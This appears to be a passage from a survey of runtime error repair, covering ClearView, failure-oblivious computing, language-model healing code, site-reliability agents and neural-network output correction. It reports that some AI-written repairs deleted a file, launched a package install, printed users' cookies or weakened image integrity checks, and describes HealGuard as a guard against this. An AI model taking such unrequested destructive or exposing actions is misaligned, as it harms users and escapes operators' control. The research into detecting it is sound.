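ClearView goes further and changes the running code. One of the attacks in its main test used a mistake in the Firefox browser that produced a negative array index. An array is a numbered list in memory that starts at 0, so a negative index points to whatever lies in front of it. The attacker had arranged for that memory to lead to malicious code. ClearView dealt with the attack in five stages:

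1. *Learning.* ClearView had recorded Firefox's values while it displayed harmless pages. The index $i$ was never negative, so ClearView stored the invariant $0 \le i$.
2. *Monitoring.* When the malicious page made Firefox jump towards the attacker's code, a monitor noticed the illegal jump, terminated Firefox and reported where it happened.
3. *Finding violated invariants.* ClearView installed temporary checks for three invariants it had learned near that place, and the attack ran twice more. ClearView looks for invariants that hold in every normal run but are broken at the last check before each failure. Only $0 \le i$ fitted.
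4. *Generating patches.* ClearView produced a patch that sets $i$ to 0 whenever it is negative. For other invariants, a patch may skip a function call or leave a function early.
5. *Evaluating patches.* If Firefox ran for ten seconds without failing, the patch counted as a success for the time being.

ClearView ranks competing patches by the score

$$(s - f) + b,$$

where $s$ is the number of successes, $f$ the number of failures, and $b$ a bonus for patches that have never failed. It keeps scoring a patch after installing it and replaces it if a better one emerges.

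With $i$ set to 0, Firefox fetched the first object in the array, which was valid but not necessarily the right one. The patch made it safe to continue the run without determining the correct index.

Firefox's programmers had apparently copied the faulty code into two other places, and the same page exploited those too. ClearView needed four attacks to patch each copy, twelve in all. It needs at least four because the first attack reveals the failure, the next two test the invariants and the fourth tests a patch. The first few victims therefore still lose their sessions. Perkins and colleagues designed ClearView for groups of computers that run the same program, so that the other computers receive the patch before anyone attacks them.

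### The Red Team exercise

The American defence research agency DARPA hired the company Sparta to attack a group of computers protected by ClearView. In February 2008 Sparta's engineers, the "Red Team", brought ten exploits that could each run malicious code in an unprotected Firefox. They had ClearView's source code and the developers' notes on its weaknesses.

ClearView blocked all ten attacks before any malicious code ran. For seven of them, it also found patches that let Firefox keep working through the attack. Patching two more required changes to ClearView's setup after the exercise. One needed it to include invariants from a function further up the chain of calls, and the other needed it to learn from more pages. The tenth would have required an invariant about the sum of several buffer lengths, which ClearView can't express.

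ClearView took 4.9 minutes on average to obtain a successful patch. Some candidate patches made Firefox crash, and ClearView discarded them. The Red Team also tried to provoke a false alarm with 57 legitimate pages and failed. With the successful patches in place, those pages looked and behaved exactly as before.

These results are good, but the preparation favoured ClearView. Its developers had trained it on twelve pages chosen to exercise the parts of Firefox with known vulnerabilities, and it learned invariants only in those parts. Learning also made loading the twelve pages take 1,600 seconds instead of 5.2, although a group of computers can share the work. In everyday use, Firefox took 1.5 times as long to load pages with the jump monitor alone and three times as long with all of ClearView's monitoring.

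ClearView also depends on what its two monitors can detect. Memory Firewall detects jumps to places where the program should never go. Like Exterminator, Heap Guard uses canaries to detect writes past the end of a block of memory and misses writes that skip over the canaries. Neither monitor would detect the web server's stray read or a wrong amount on an invoice.

The evaluation of patches has the same limitation. ClearView lowers a patch's score when a monitor raises an alarm or the program crashes, so a patch that made Firefox display the wrong text without triggering either would keep a perfect score. In the exercise, people ruled this out by comparing pages.

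### Wrong answers without a crash

The main objection to every method of forced continuation is that it can hide an error that a crash would have revealed. Suppose a program reads a price from outside a buffer, receives an invented 0 and adds it to an invoice. The invoice goes out on time with the wrong total, and nobody has a reason to check it.

Rinard replies that errors in a server tend not to spread far, because the server handles each request more or less separately and then waits for the next one. If the added code discards every stray write, the damage stays within the data for one request and disappears with it. The request then often fails an ordinary check, as in Mutt and Sendmail, so the user gets an error message instead of a wrong answer. Rinard and colleagues also point out that a program without memory errors can still be wrong, and that stopping a program also harms users,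 such as the Pine user who can't read any mail.

Some evidence for failure-oblivious computing comes from daily use. A failure-oblivious version of Apache served the research group's own website for nine months, with about 400 outside requests a day and repeated attacks, and nobody complained. Sendmail delivered hundreds of thousands of messages correctly over several days, despite making an invalid memory access every time it checked for mail. The absence of complaints is weak evidence, because users don't report errors they don't notice. The tests also covered only a few known defects, in programs whose output a person can usually judge at a glance.

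The evidence for the objection comes from programs that did not use forced continuation. When Lowell and colleagues planted faults in nvi and Postgres, 7 to 9 percent of the runs finished without a crash but with wrong output. Wrong values can therefore reach the output unnoticed, and removing crashes gives them more opportunities to do so. But nothing prevented these programs from crashing, so the usual policy of stopping at an error doesn't guarantee correct answers either.

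No experiment described here measured how often forced continuation turns a crash into a wrong answer. The case for forced continuation is therefore reasonably strong for a web or mail server, where requests are separate and users can see the result, but weak for long calculations in which each result feeds into the next. Rinard and colleagues advise against it for many numerical programs, and Perkins and colleagues advise against it for compilers, where a small error can end up in every program the compiler translates. Anyone using such a repair has to decide beforehand whether an interruption or a wrong answer would do more harm in their system.

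Another risk is that developers have less reason to fix errors that their programs survive. Rinard and colleagues suggest banning failure-oblivious compilation during development, and their compiler can log each invalid access so that an administrator can see these errors.

### What became standard

The experiments in this section date from 2000 to 2021, and most of the systems were research prototypes. The methods that spread were the simple ones. Bhat and colleagues wrote in 2021 that deployed services typically restart after a crash or run several copies of a program. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running server software, restarts a crashed program by default. It waits longer before each successive restart, because a program with a deterministic defect may otherwise crash and restart without pause.

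Programs also still normally stop after an invalid memory access, as in the NGINX flaw that Rapid7 described in 2024. Newer research systems continue past the error, but try to do so with something better than an invented number. Healer, for example, uses a language model to write the missing error handling while the program waits.

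## Repairs written or chosen by language models

FIRestarter relies on error handling that programmers wrote beforehand, but a language model can write new handling during a crash. A model can also do the work of a service's operators, choosing among repairs such as restarting the service or returning it to an earlier version.

### Writing a repair during the crash

Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Agentic Runtime Healing*, presented Healer, a system for Python programs. In Python, an operation that fails raises an *exception*, and if no code handles the exception, the program ends. Healer intervenes at that point:

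1. It pauses the program at the failed line.
2. It collects the error message, the source code and the current values of the variables, and passes them to a language model.
3. The model writes a few lines of Python, the *healing code*, which should put the variables into a state from which the program can go on.
4. Healer runs this code on the paused program's variables. If the healing code fails too, the program ends as it would have without Healer.
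5. Otherwise, the program continues at the next line.

Healer changes only the program's state, so the defect stays in the source code.

One example comes from SOS, a tool that collects system logs. SOS computes a path for a temporary directory and then creates the directory. If the directory already exists, the creation fails, and SOS crashes and loses the logs it has collected. Retrying would also fail, because the directory would still be there. The model's code adds "_tmp" to the path and creates that directory instead. The function returns the new path, and SOS continues. This works as long as all later code uses the returned path instead of computing the old one again.

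In the first tests, on 1,185 errors in short programs, GPT-4 kept the program running in 72.8 percent of cases and got it to produce the correct result in 39.6 percent. Retrying would never have worked, because the errors were deterministic. Ignoring the failed code and continuing gave the correct result in only 4.3 percent of cases.

These figures also give a rough measure of the main danger of forced continuation, that it turns a crash into a wrong answer. Of the runs that GPT-4 kept going, the share that ended with a wrong result was

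$$\frac{72.8 - 39.6}{72.8} \approx 46\%.$$

The share was even higher for 47 additional errors from newer exercises, which Sun and colleagues included because GPT-4 could not have seen the solutions in training. The program continued in 77 percent of these cases but was correct in only 17 percent. Greater difficulty may explain part of the difference.

Sun and colleagues also read 204 pieces of healing code that had led to wrong results. Some skipped most of the failed block, and others left out a needed return statement. About three quarters of the samples followed patterns that a simple check could recognise before the code runs, such as importing a library or assigning a new value. Developers could therefore limit Healer to the kinds of change they consider harmless, although it would then repair fewer errors.

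### Errors from real projects

GPT-4 is now an old model and short exercises are an easy test, so *Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces HealBench, a collection of errors from larger projects. Its motivating example is a defect in vLLM, a program that serves language models to many users. In older versions, a single request with a specially made one-pixel image could raise an unhandled exception and crash the whole server, ending everyone else's requests too. A model given the mismatched image dimensions could reject that one request and keep the server running.

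Tan and colleagues started from existing collections of defects for which the developers' own fix is known. They ran each project's tests on the faulty version, recorded every error, and then narrowed the list down:

| Reason for removal | Errors removed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| (all recorded errors) | | 22,341 |
| Not a suitable run-time error, for example a failed test comparison or a missing package | 17,435 | 4,906 |
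| The process could not continue, for example because it ran out of memory | 450 | 4,456 |
| Duplicate, or unrelated to the known defect | 4,178 | 278 |
| Rejected by hand | 13 | 265 |

Most of the discarded entries were not crashes of the program, so the final number does not mean that healing applies to only one error in a hundred. But the 450 errors in the second step show a real limit, because healing needs a live process. In the web server example, the operating system kills the process after the stray read. Python checks the bounds of its lists, so a similar defect in a Python program would normally raise an exception that a model could handle. HealBench contains 24 errors of this type.

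The 265 errors come from 18 projects. Nearly 62 percent are from two, the data-analysis library pandas and the numerical library NumPy, so the overall results depend heavily on these two. For each error, a run of the fixed version shows the correct result. These runs pass through a median of 37 files and 130 functions, far more than a programming exercise would.

Healer's model receives the error and the surrounding code and has to return healing code. Tan and colleagues compared Healer with three general coding agents, mini-SWE-agent, OpenHands and Codex. Before writing a repair, these agents can search the project's files and run small pieces of code in the paused process to inspect its variables. The agents can also give up and let the original exception through.

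An example from the plotting library Matplotlib shows why the ability to search matters. The program tries to get the renderer, the object that does the drawing, from a part of a figure, and crashes because the part has none. Another file shows that the whole figure holds the renderer, which a model limited to the failed function would have had to guess. The healing code makes the variable refer to the whole figure instead, and the program continues.

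Each method ran once on every error with each of three language models. The table gives the share of errors after which the program continued to the end of the tested operation, followed by the share in which it also passed the test:

| Method | GPT-5.6-Terra | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healer | 29.4% / 17.0% | 24.9% / 10.9% | 7.9% / 4.9% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 36.6% / 24.5% | 20.4% / 16.2% | 32.8% / 25.3% |
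| OpenHands | 29.8% / 21.5% | 9.4% / 8.3% | 15.5% / 12.1% |
| Codex | 38.11% / 28.68% | 20.0% / 15.5% | 26.4% / 20.8% |

In the best setting, Codex with GPT-5.6-Terra, the program continued after 101 errors and passed the test after 76 of them, so about a quarter of the runs that continued gave a wrong result. With Healer and the same model, 33 of the 78 runs that continued gave a wrong result, or 42 percent. The agents' extra tools probably account for some of this difference, but the experiment did not test them separately.

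The rates are lower than GPT-4's, although the models are newer, because the errors are harder. One repair often leads directly to another crash, and each repair starts from the state the previous one left. With GPT-5.6-Terra, Codex had a median of four recorded crashes per run and mini-SWE-agent had seven.

The figures also slightly understate what the methods can do. In 407 of the 3,180 attempts, the test equipment failed, and Tan and colleagues count these as failed repairs. Stronger models than these three also exist, so the best result is not an upper limit.

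Success varied widely between projects. Codex with GPT-5.6-Terra repaired 8 of 10 errors in the web-crawling tool Scrapy, but only 15 of 84 in pandas and 9 of 80 in NumPy. Scrapy's ten errors are too few for a firm conclusion, but the lower success rates in pandas and NumPy fit the advice of Rinard and colleagues against forced continuation in many numerical programs.

Sometimes the right repair is to let the exception stand. Tan and colleagues give the example of a function that expects a pair of numbers but receives only one. Healing code that returns the single number keeps the program running but removes a check on the input, so the correct response is to raise the exception that rejects the input.

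### Damage that the test does not show

A run can pass its test and still do harm. The web browser qutebrowser keeps a stored copy of its ad-blocking rules, and one of the errors occurs when that copy is unreadable. The developers' fix reports the problem and leaves the file alone. Healer's and mini-SWE-agent's code both deleted the file before reporting the problem. The test checks only the error message, so it can't detect the deletion. In another case, the healing code started a separate program from inside the running process to install a missing package, though the installation failed. In a third, it printed the contents of users' cookies, which can give access to their sessions.

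A repair can also cause harm later. Pillow, a Python image library, raises an exception when an image file is cut short. An agent can get past this by turning on the setting LOAD_TRUNCATED_IMAGES, which lets the program load the incomplete image and continue. But the setting applies to the whole process, and while it is on, Pillow also skips some integrity checks on later images. Pillow may then accept a damaged file it would otherwise have rejected, in code far from the repair.

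### HealGuard and taint analysis

Tan and colleagues designed HealGuard, alongside HealBench, to catch such effects. Developers first list the operations they want to protect and name the *key input* of each. For deleting a file, the key input is the file's path. For a security check, it is the condition that decides whether the check runs, which in Pillow's case is the LOAD_TRUNCATED_IMAGES setting.

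The model must then write its healing code in HealCore, a restricted subset of Python. HealCore code cannot build and run other code, define new functions or classes, access Python's internals, or import modules outside an approved list. HealGuard checks the code before it runs and rejects any that breaks these rules. The code can still make ordinary repairs, such as giving a variable a new value, and the restrictions make it easier to tell what the code changes.

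Next comes *taint analysis*. It marks certain values as untrusted, or tainted, and follows where they go. Any value that the program calculates from a tainted value becomes tainted too. In HealGuard, everything that the healing code has calculated or changed is tainted. Let $S$ be the set of all calls to protected operations in a run, and let $\tau(s)$ be the set of repairs whose values have reached the key input of call $s$. The run is safe if no repair has reached any of them:

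$$\tau(s) = \varnothing \quad \text{for every } s \in S.$$

This is a safety property, and a monitor placed just before each protected call can enforce it by blocking the call.

HealGuard checks the rule in two stages. The *static* check runs after the healing code but before the program resumes, and searches the program's source code for a path along which a tainted value could reach a protected operation. If it finds one, HealGuard refuses the repair and raises the original exception. If it can rule out every path, the program continues. If the code is too complicated to decide, the program continues with the *dynamic* check switched on. This check inspects each protected call just before it happens and blocks it unless HealGuard can establish that the key input does not depend on the repair.

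In one case, a program crashes because it loops incorrectly over a table of message headers. The healing code loops over it correctly and builds the text "HTTP_X_TEST", which is tainted. The program passes this text to a function from an outside library and uses the result to set an environment variable, which the developers have protected. The static check can't follow the text through the outside function and returns "unknown". The dynamic check can't prove that the result is independent of the repair, so it blocks the call. Blocking it is correct under the rule, because the result comes from the repaired text. But HealGuard would also have blocked the call if the outside function had ignored its input.

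Tan and colleagues tested the checks on 342 unsafe cases, in which a value from the repair reaches a protected operation, and 342 safe ones:

| Check | Unsafe cases blocked | Safe cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 177 | 12 |
| Dynamic, on the cases that remained | 165 | 222 |
| Both together | 342 of 342 | 234 of 342 |

The static check is usually right when it blocks something, but it missed almost half of the unsafe cases. The dynamic check blocks whenever there is doubt, so it caught the rest but also blocked two thirds of the remaining safe cases. The perfect score means little unless it is reported with the 234 false alarms, because a guard that blocked everything would also have caught all 342 unsafe cases.

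The cases are also artificial. Tan and colleagues generated them from templates around 62 recorded repairs, and the checks judged saved records instead of stopping live programs. A more realistic comparison used the 265 runs of mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.6-Terra. Reviewers labelled 17 of these unsafe. HealGuard's checks flagged all 17, along with 49 of the other 248, a false alarm rate of 20 percent instead of 68. Across all twelve combinations of method and model, the checks flagged 95 of the 545 runs that passed their tests. Nobody has labelled all 95, so the number of real violations is unknown.

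A false alarm from the static check does little harm, because the program ends with the same exception as it would have without a repair. A missed violation can permanently delete a file, so it makes sense to accept many false alarms. The guard still has gaps. Refusing a repair doesn't undo changes the healing code has already made. Taint analysis follows values but not decisions, so HealGuard doesn't detect the connection when a repaired value only determines whether the program deletes a file at a fixed path. It also protects only the operations on the developers' list, so someone must have thought of Pillow's setting beforehand. Assertions have the same weakness. Tan and colleagues advise against using such repairs in production without declared protections and stronger isolation.

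Developers can avoid generated code by defining the repairs themselves. Tan and colleagues cite DaiFu, which recovers crashed neural network training jobs in this way. The developers' actions update the job's code, configuration and data without restarting it. People can review these actions in advance, but they have to anticipate what may go wrong.

### Agents that repair online services

A large online service consists of many programs on many machines. An online shop may have one program for the shopping basket, another for payments and a third for currencies. A failure in such a service often leaves no single paused process to repair. Site reliability engineers, the people who keep these services running, read the alerts and logs, work out which program is at fault, and then restart it, give it more resources, change its configuration or patch its code. They can also *roll back* the program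 to its previous version, which is often the quickest repair because many failures begin with a change. In a study cited in the SRE-Marathon paper, defects in code and configuration caused 39.5 percent of the most serious incidents at a large cloud service.

Language-model agents can use the same tools. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 90 problems in working copies of such services, which run on Kubernetes. The agent handles one incident at a time, though some incidents combine several faults. It first submits a diagnosis and then tries to *mitigate* the failure by removing the fault and restoring the service. A language model grades the diagnosis against a checklist of nine questions, and a program checks the mitigation by inspecting the live service. Inspecting the service matters because an alert can disappear while the defect remains. In ITBench, an older benchmark,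 repeatedly restarting components was enough to pass 8 of 18 repair problems.

Success depended on both the agent and the model. These results are from runs without distracting side events:

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Failure mitigated | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% |
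| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% |

Stratus, an agent built for such repairs, can undo a failed one and try another, which helps explain why it mitigated more failures than it diagnosed. With Sonnet 4.6, it mitigated the failure in 89 percent of runs when its diagnosis was correct and in 62 percent when it was wrong. Sometimes it applied the usual remedy for a familiar symptom without identifying the cause. At other times it found that the failure persisted and revised its theory of the cause.

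Clark and colleagues repeated the test with short, harmless disturbances elsewhere in the system, such as a component that crashes and recovers on its own. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 then mitigated only 61.1 percent of the failures. The agents tended to pursue the first abnormality they found, and in several cases they found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it because it didn't fit the explanation they were pursuing.

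The agents also struggled with failures that outlast their trigger. In one problem, requests between programs time out after 50 milliseconds, and the sender retries each one up to 30 times. The service works until a brief shortage of processor time delays requests. The retries then overload the service, so more requests time out, and the overload continues after the shortage ends. In such problems, the agents usually found the bad setting but not the resource limit that made the service vulnerable. They sometimes ended the failure anyway by correcting the setting and restarting the programs, which cleared the backlog. In one run of a related problem, an agent attributed the failure to a network rule that didn't exist, and its proposed repairs targeted that rule.

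### Diagnosis without repair

Some tests cover only diagnosis, not repair, which makes agents easier to compare. In live runs, the same planted fault can be mild one time and severe the next. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses recordings of 754 incidents to answer agents' queries about the system. The best of eleven models named both the faulty component and the type of fault in 78 percent of cases on one service and 68 percent on another.

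GPT-5 reached a correct diagnosis without collecting the necessary evidence in 33 percent of all cases on the first service and 29 percent on the other. This is acceptable if the next step is easy and reversible, like a restart, but more worrying if the agent is about to change code.

Diagnosis is also becoming cheaper. In *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026), a program without any agent passed 80 of 105 diagnoses on faults from SREGym-Lite, a reduced version of SREGym. The program collects the evidence, and a model called Jev only selects among possible causes and observations. The median diagnosis took 14.6 seconds. The software company Datadog trained its own model, Scout 1.0, to keep the cost of each investigation low. Scout examines alerts before an engineer begins work, according to *Datadog launches Scout 1.0 for production issue checks* (Sugue, 2026).

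### Sixty faults in one run

In practice, incidents can overlap, and the system isn't reset between them. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injects about sixty faults into a service over an hour, at an increasing rate, and monitors it for another half hour. The benchmark removes each fault after four to twelve minutes. On average, about six faults are active at once, with up to eleven at the peak. Some are plausible code changes that pass the program's own tests but fail in operation.

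The agent isn't told when a fault begins. Every two minutes it receives the alerts so far and has 110 seconds to act. Overlapping faults make the alerts hard to interpret. Depending on the service, 39 to 76 percent of the alerts could have come from more than one active fault.

The score follows each fault $f$ through three stages. Let $a_f$ be 1 if the agent has grouped an alert from the fault into the right incident, $b_f$ be 1 if it has named the faulty program and the exact item at fault, and $c_f$ be 1 if it has repaired the fault while it was still active. Each is 0 otherwise. With $F$ as the set of all faults,

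$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{3\,|F|} \left(1 - \frac{d}{2}\right) \sum_{f \in F} a_f \bigl(1 + b_f (1 + c_f)\bigr),$$

where $d$ is 1 if the agent attempted a forbidden operation, such as reading protected secrets, and 0 if it did not. Suppose there are four faults. The agent groups, locates and repairs one of them, only groups another, and misses the other two. The score is then $100 \times \frac{1}{4} \times (1 + \frac{1}{3}) = 33.3$. A single forbidden attempt would halve it to 16.7.

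Tian and colleagues compared ten methods. Nine use a language model, either Kimi K2.5 or GPT-5.6 Luna. The tenth, Runbook, uses none and follows a fixed table, for example "roll back if the error rate is high". Keep-agent groups the alerts by fixed rules and calls the model once per turn to choose causes and repairs. RAG also makes one call per turn but leaves the grouping to the model. ORBIT keeps its own notes and plans from one turn to the next. The table shows a selection, with averages over three services. The fifth column compares the number of failed or slow user requests with a run in which nobody intervened, so a figure above 100 percent means that users were worse off:

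| Method and model | Grouped | Located | Repaired in time | Failed or slow requests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent, Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 92.1% | 41.3 |
| Runbook, no model | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 111.0% | 33.5 |
| ORBIT, Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 0% | 0% | 92.8% | 25.6 |
| RAG, Kimi K2.5 | 42.6% | 39.8% | 0% | 150.5% | 23.5 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 85.6% | 20.4 |

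Keep-agent had the best score, 41.3, but almost all of its points came from grouping and locating rather than from repair. Runbook, the fixed table, repaired the most faults while they were active, at 2.4 percent. The best result with a language model was 2.3 percent.

### Right service, wrong remedy

Two runs with the same type of fault show how a repair can succeed or fail. In both, someone apparently gave a program a bad image tag during an update. The tag specifies which packaged version of the program Kubernetes should start. Rolling back the update fixes the fault.

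In the first run, the fault hits a shop's checkout program at minute 62, while four other faults are active. Keep-agent groups the right alerts, identifies the program and rolls it back at minute 65. The checkout is healthy by minute 70 and stays healthy until the benchmark removes the fault at minute 72. In the second run, on a different shop, Claude Code also identifies the right program, but it makes two configuration changes that have no effect, and the benchmark's safety rules reject a third attempt. Claude Code rolls the program back at minute 52. The benchmark removes the fault at minute 54, before the rollback takes effect, so the repair doesn't count.

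The second run is more typical. For most methods that acted at all, more than half of the actions targeted a program that really was faulty but applied the wrong remedy. ReAct, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and calling tools, took 46 actions with Kimi K2.5, and 44 of them were on faults that were never repaired. As faults accumulated, agents mostly wrote more reports. ReAct went from about 4 reports per turn to 36 but investigated only about as much as before.

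### When intervention makes things worse

With Kimi K2.5, four methods caused at least 24 percent more failed or slow requests than no intervention. RAG did worst, with 50 percent more. One likely reason is that 47 percent of RAG's 68 actions were applied to programs with no active fault. Restarting or rolling back a healthy program can interrupt the requests it is handling.

But the measure is noisy, and some of the differences may be due to chance. ORBIT carried out no repairs, so its runs should have matched the run without intervention, but they came out at 92.8 percent with Kimi K2.5 and 98.6 percent with GPT-5.6 Luna. OpsMem, another of the methods, took only five actions in its three runs with Kimi K2.5 and still ended at 124.3 percent. Either those actions did a lot of damage or the runs differed for other reasons. With GPT-5.6 Luna, all four harmful methods did better than no intervention.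 The results show that an agent can locate many faults without helping users, as RAG did, but they don't establish how much harm its repairs caused.

### Why the two benchmarks differ so much

SREGym's best agent mitigated 78.5 percent of failures, while no method in SRE-Marathon repaired more than 2.4 percent. SRE-Marathon's weaker models explain only part of the gap. Both benchmarks used Kimi K2.5, which mitigated 40.4 percent of SREGym's failures but repaired at most 2.3 percent of SRE-Marathon's.

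Lack of time probably explains much of the low repair rate in SRE-Marathon. In SREGym, an agent knows that an incident exists and has 30 minutes to deal with it. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 took nearly 13 minutes on average to mitigate one, counting runs that timed out as 30 minutes. No fault in SRE-Marathon lasts that long. Real faults don't usually disappear after twelve minutes, so the low repair rate partly reflects the benchmark's deliberately harsh schedule.

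ReAct's results under lighter loads support this. With five faults that stayed until the end of the run, it repaired 50 percent, compared with 18 percent with ten such faults and 0.6 percent in the full marathon. Its ability to group alerts hardly changed. The shorter runs also differed in other ways, such as how often the agent could act, so they don't isolate the effect of the number of faults.

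Tian and colleagues chose Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna for their low cost and state that neither is the most capable model. Their results therefore don't show what the strongest models could do under the same conditions. Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Devin Oncall*, report that Cognition's agent diagnosed and mitigated every failure in SREGym-Lite, the easier format of SREGym. They say earlier agents settled on an answer too quickly and attempted large code changes when a rollback would have been enough, much as Claude Code tried other changes before the rollback in the marathon. At one customer, the investment platform AngelList, Devin Oncall has handled half of all incidents from start to finish on its own.

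## Correcting a neural network's outputs and weights

A repair can correct a neural network's output for the current input only, or it can change the weights, which also affects the outputs for later inputs. Correcting one output can take less than a millisecond, while changing the weights takes seconds to days.

### Reordering the scores

*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) adds one layer to the end of a trained network. The layer enforces rules that require the output scores to be in a certain order when the input meets a condition. Nine of the ten ACAS Xu rules from *Reluplex* have this form. The layer doesn't enforce the remaining rule, which limits the size of a score.

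One rule concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the aircraft itself. It applies when the distance is at least 55,948 feet, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second and the intruder's speed is at most 60. Clear of conflict must then not be the worst-rated advisory. Leino and colleagues treat the highest score as the best. If $y_0$ is the score for clear of conflict and $y_1$ to $y_4$ are the scores for the four turns, at least one turn must score lower:

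$$y_1 < y_0 \;\text{ or }\; y_2 < y_0 \;\text{ or }\; y_3 < y_0 \;\text{ or }\; y_4 < y_0.$$

For every input, the layer does the following:

1. It finds the rules whose conditions the input meets. If the scores already satisfy them, it passes the scores on unchanged.
2. Otherwise, it lists the different ways to satisfy the rules, such as "weak right below clear of conflict". It starts with those that let the network's first choice stay first.
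3. It takes the first one that doesn't contradict itself. A contradiction would be a demand that A rank below B and B below A.
4. It puts the advisories in an order that fits, with the network's first choice on top if possible.
5. It sorts the original scores from highest to lowest and assigns them to the advisories in the new order.

Leino and colleagues illustrate this with invented scores:

| Advisory | Score before | Score after |
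|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 100 | 300 |
| Weak left | 900 | 900 |
| Weak right | 300 | 140 |
| Strong left | 140 | 100 |
| Strong right | 500 | 500 |

"Clear of conflict" had the lowest score, which broke the rule. The layer ranked "weak right" below it, and "clear of conflict" moved up to third place. The aircraft still turns weakly left. Swapping only the two lowest scores would also have satisfied the rule, so the layer doesn't always make the smallest possible change.

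The lower scores matter because the sensors are imprecise. ACAS Xu weighs the scores over several possible intruder positions, so an advisory that ranks second or third at each one can rank first overall.

### What the added layer guarantees

Let $f$ be the network with the added layer, and let $\Phi(x, y)$ mean that the scores $y$ obey all the rules for the input $x$. Leino and colleagues prove that

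$$\text{if some } y \text{ satisfies } \Phi(x, y), \text{ then } \Phi(x, f(x)) \text{ holds.}$$

The proof doesn't depend on the weights, so even a badly trained network satisfies the rules once it has this layer. The layer also keeps the network's first choice whenever the rules allow it. Leino and colleagues call this property transparency, as Ligatti and colleagues do for monitors that edit a program's actions. The layer can so turn a correct choice into a wrong one only where the rules exclude the correct choice.

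The guarantee holds only if all the rules that apply to an input can be satisfied at once. Suppose one rule ranks A below B for inputs up to 0.5, and another ranks A above B for inputs from 0.5 upwards. At 0.5, no order satisfies both, so the layer returns no scores. In an aircraft, some other component would then have to choose the advisory.

Of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, 36 violated at least one rule that applied to them. With the added layer, all 36 satisfied the nine rules it can handle. On a desktop graphics processor, the layer took 0.26 milliseconds for these networks and at most 0.82 milliseconds in the other main tests. An aircraft's computer would be slower, but ACAS Xu has a second between advisories. The time depends on the rules and the number of outputs, not on the size of the network.

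Leino and colleagues also report 100 percent accuracy for the corrected networks. The test labels came from the original networks, because the training data isn't public. The figure therefore means that correction hardly ever changed the networks' first choice on the test inputs. It doesn't measure whether that choice was right.

An advisory that obeys a rule can still be wrong. Under another rule, clear of conflict must not be the first choice when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and approaching. If the network ranks it first anyway, the layer has to put one of the four turns on top, but the rule doesn't specify which. A mistaken rule is worse, because the layer enforces it too. Boniol and colleagues found that some of the ten rules conflict with the reference tables.

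### Gates around unverified regions

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*, change units inside the network, but only for inputs from regions where the network might break a rule. They prepare the repair before the system runs:

1. A verifier, a program similar to Reluplex, tries to prove the rule for the whole region that it covers.
2. If the proof fails, the method cuts the region in two and examines each half, and continues until it can't divide the pieces any further.
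3. In each piece that still has no proof, it finds an input that breaks the rule and works out which unit contributes most to the violation. It replaces that unit's output with a fixed value that reduces the violation. It repeats this, with other units if necessary, until the verifier can prove the rule for the piece.
4. It stores the altered copy of the network together with the boundaries of the piece.

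During operation, a gate compares each input with these boundaries. It sends inputs from a repaired piece to the altered copy and all other inputs to the original network.

Dong and colleagues tried this on 36 ACAS Xu networks that had violated a rule. On average, they repaired 98.46 percent of the pieces in a network and changed about three of its 300 units for each piece. The published percentages imply that six pieces in four networks remained unrepaired. They suggest raising an alarm when an input falls inside one of these pieces. The repaired networks gave the same advisory as the originals on 97.51 percent of test inputs where the original had obeyed the rule. Preparation took about six minutes per network.

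The gates are necessary because an altered copy can be much less accurate on other inputs. In tests with handwritten digits, each repair made a network give the same answer for all images almost identical to a chosen one. Dong and colleagues then removed the gates and used the altered copies on all test images. Copies of a network with three hidden layers kept 98.69 percent of the original's accuracy on average, but copies of one with seven kept only 65.52 percent. For colour photographs, the figures were 84.98 and 60.42 percent.

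### Adjusting activations

*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that also leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts activations while the network computes. The system is mainly meant to protect networks against adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake.

DeepProv first records the activations for ordinary and adversarial inputs. It trains a second network to tell the two kinds of record apart, and notes which units influence this network's verdict most. If a unit is active only on adversarial inputs, DeepProv sets it to zero. For other influential units, it moves the activation $a$ part of the way towards $r$, a typical value for ordinary inputs:

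$$a_{\text{new}} = a + s\,(r - a), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

With $s = 0.5$, an activation of 8 whose typical value is 2 becomes 5. Ben Hmida and colleagues report that adjusting a single layer improved accuracy on adversarial inputs by about 55 percent on average.

DeepProv keeps an adjustment if it raises accuracy on adversarial inputs by more than it lowers accuracy on ordinary ones. This rule gives the two kinds of input equal weight. For example, DeepProv would accept an adjustment that gains 11 percentage points on adversarial inputs and loses 10 on ordinary ones, but the network would make fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 48 percent of its inputs were adversarial.

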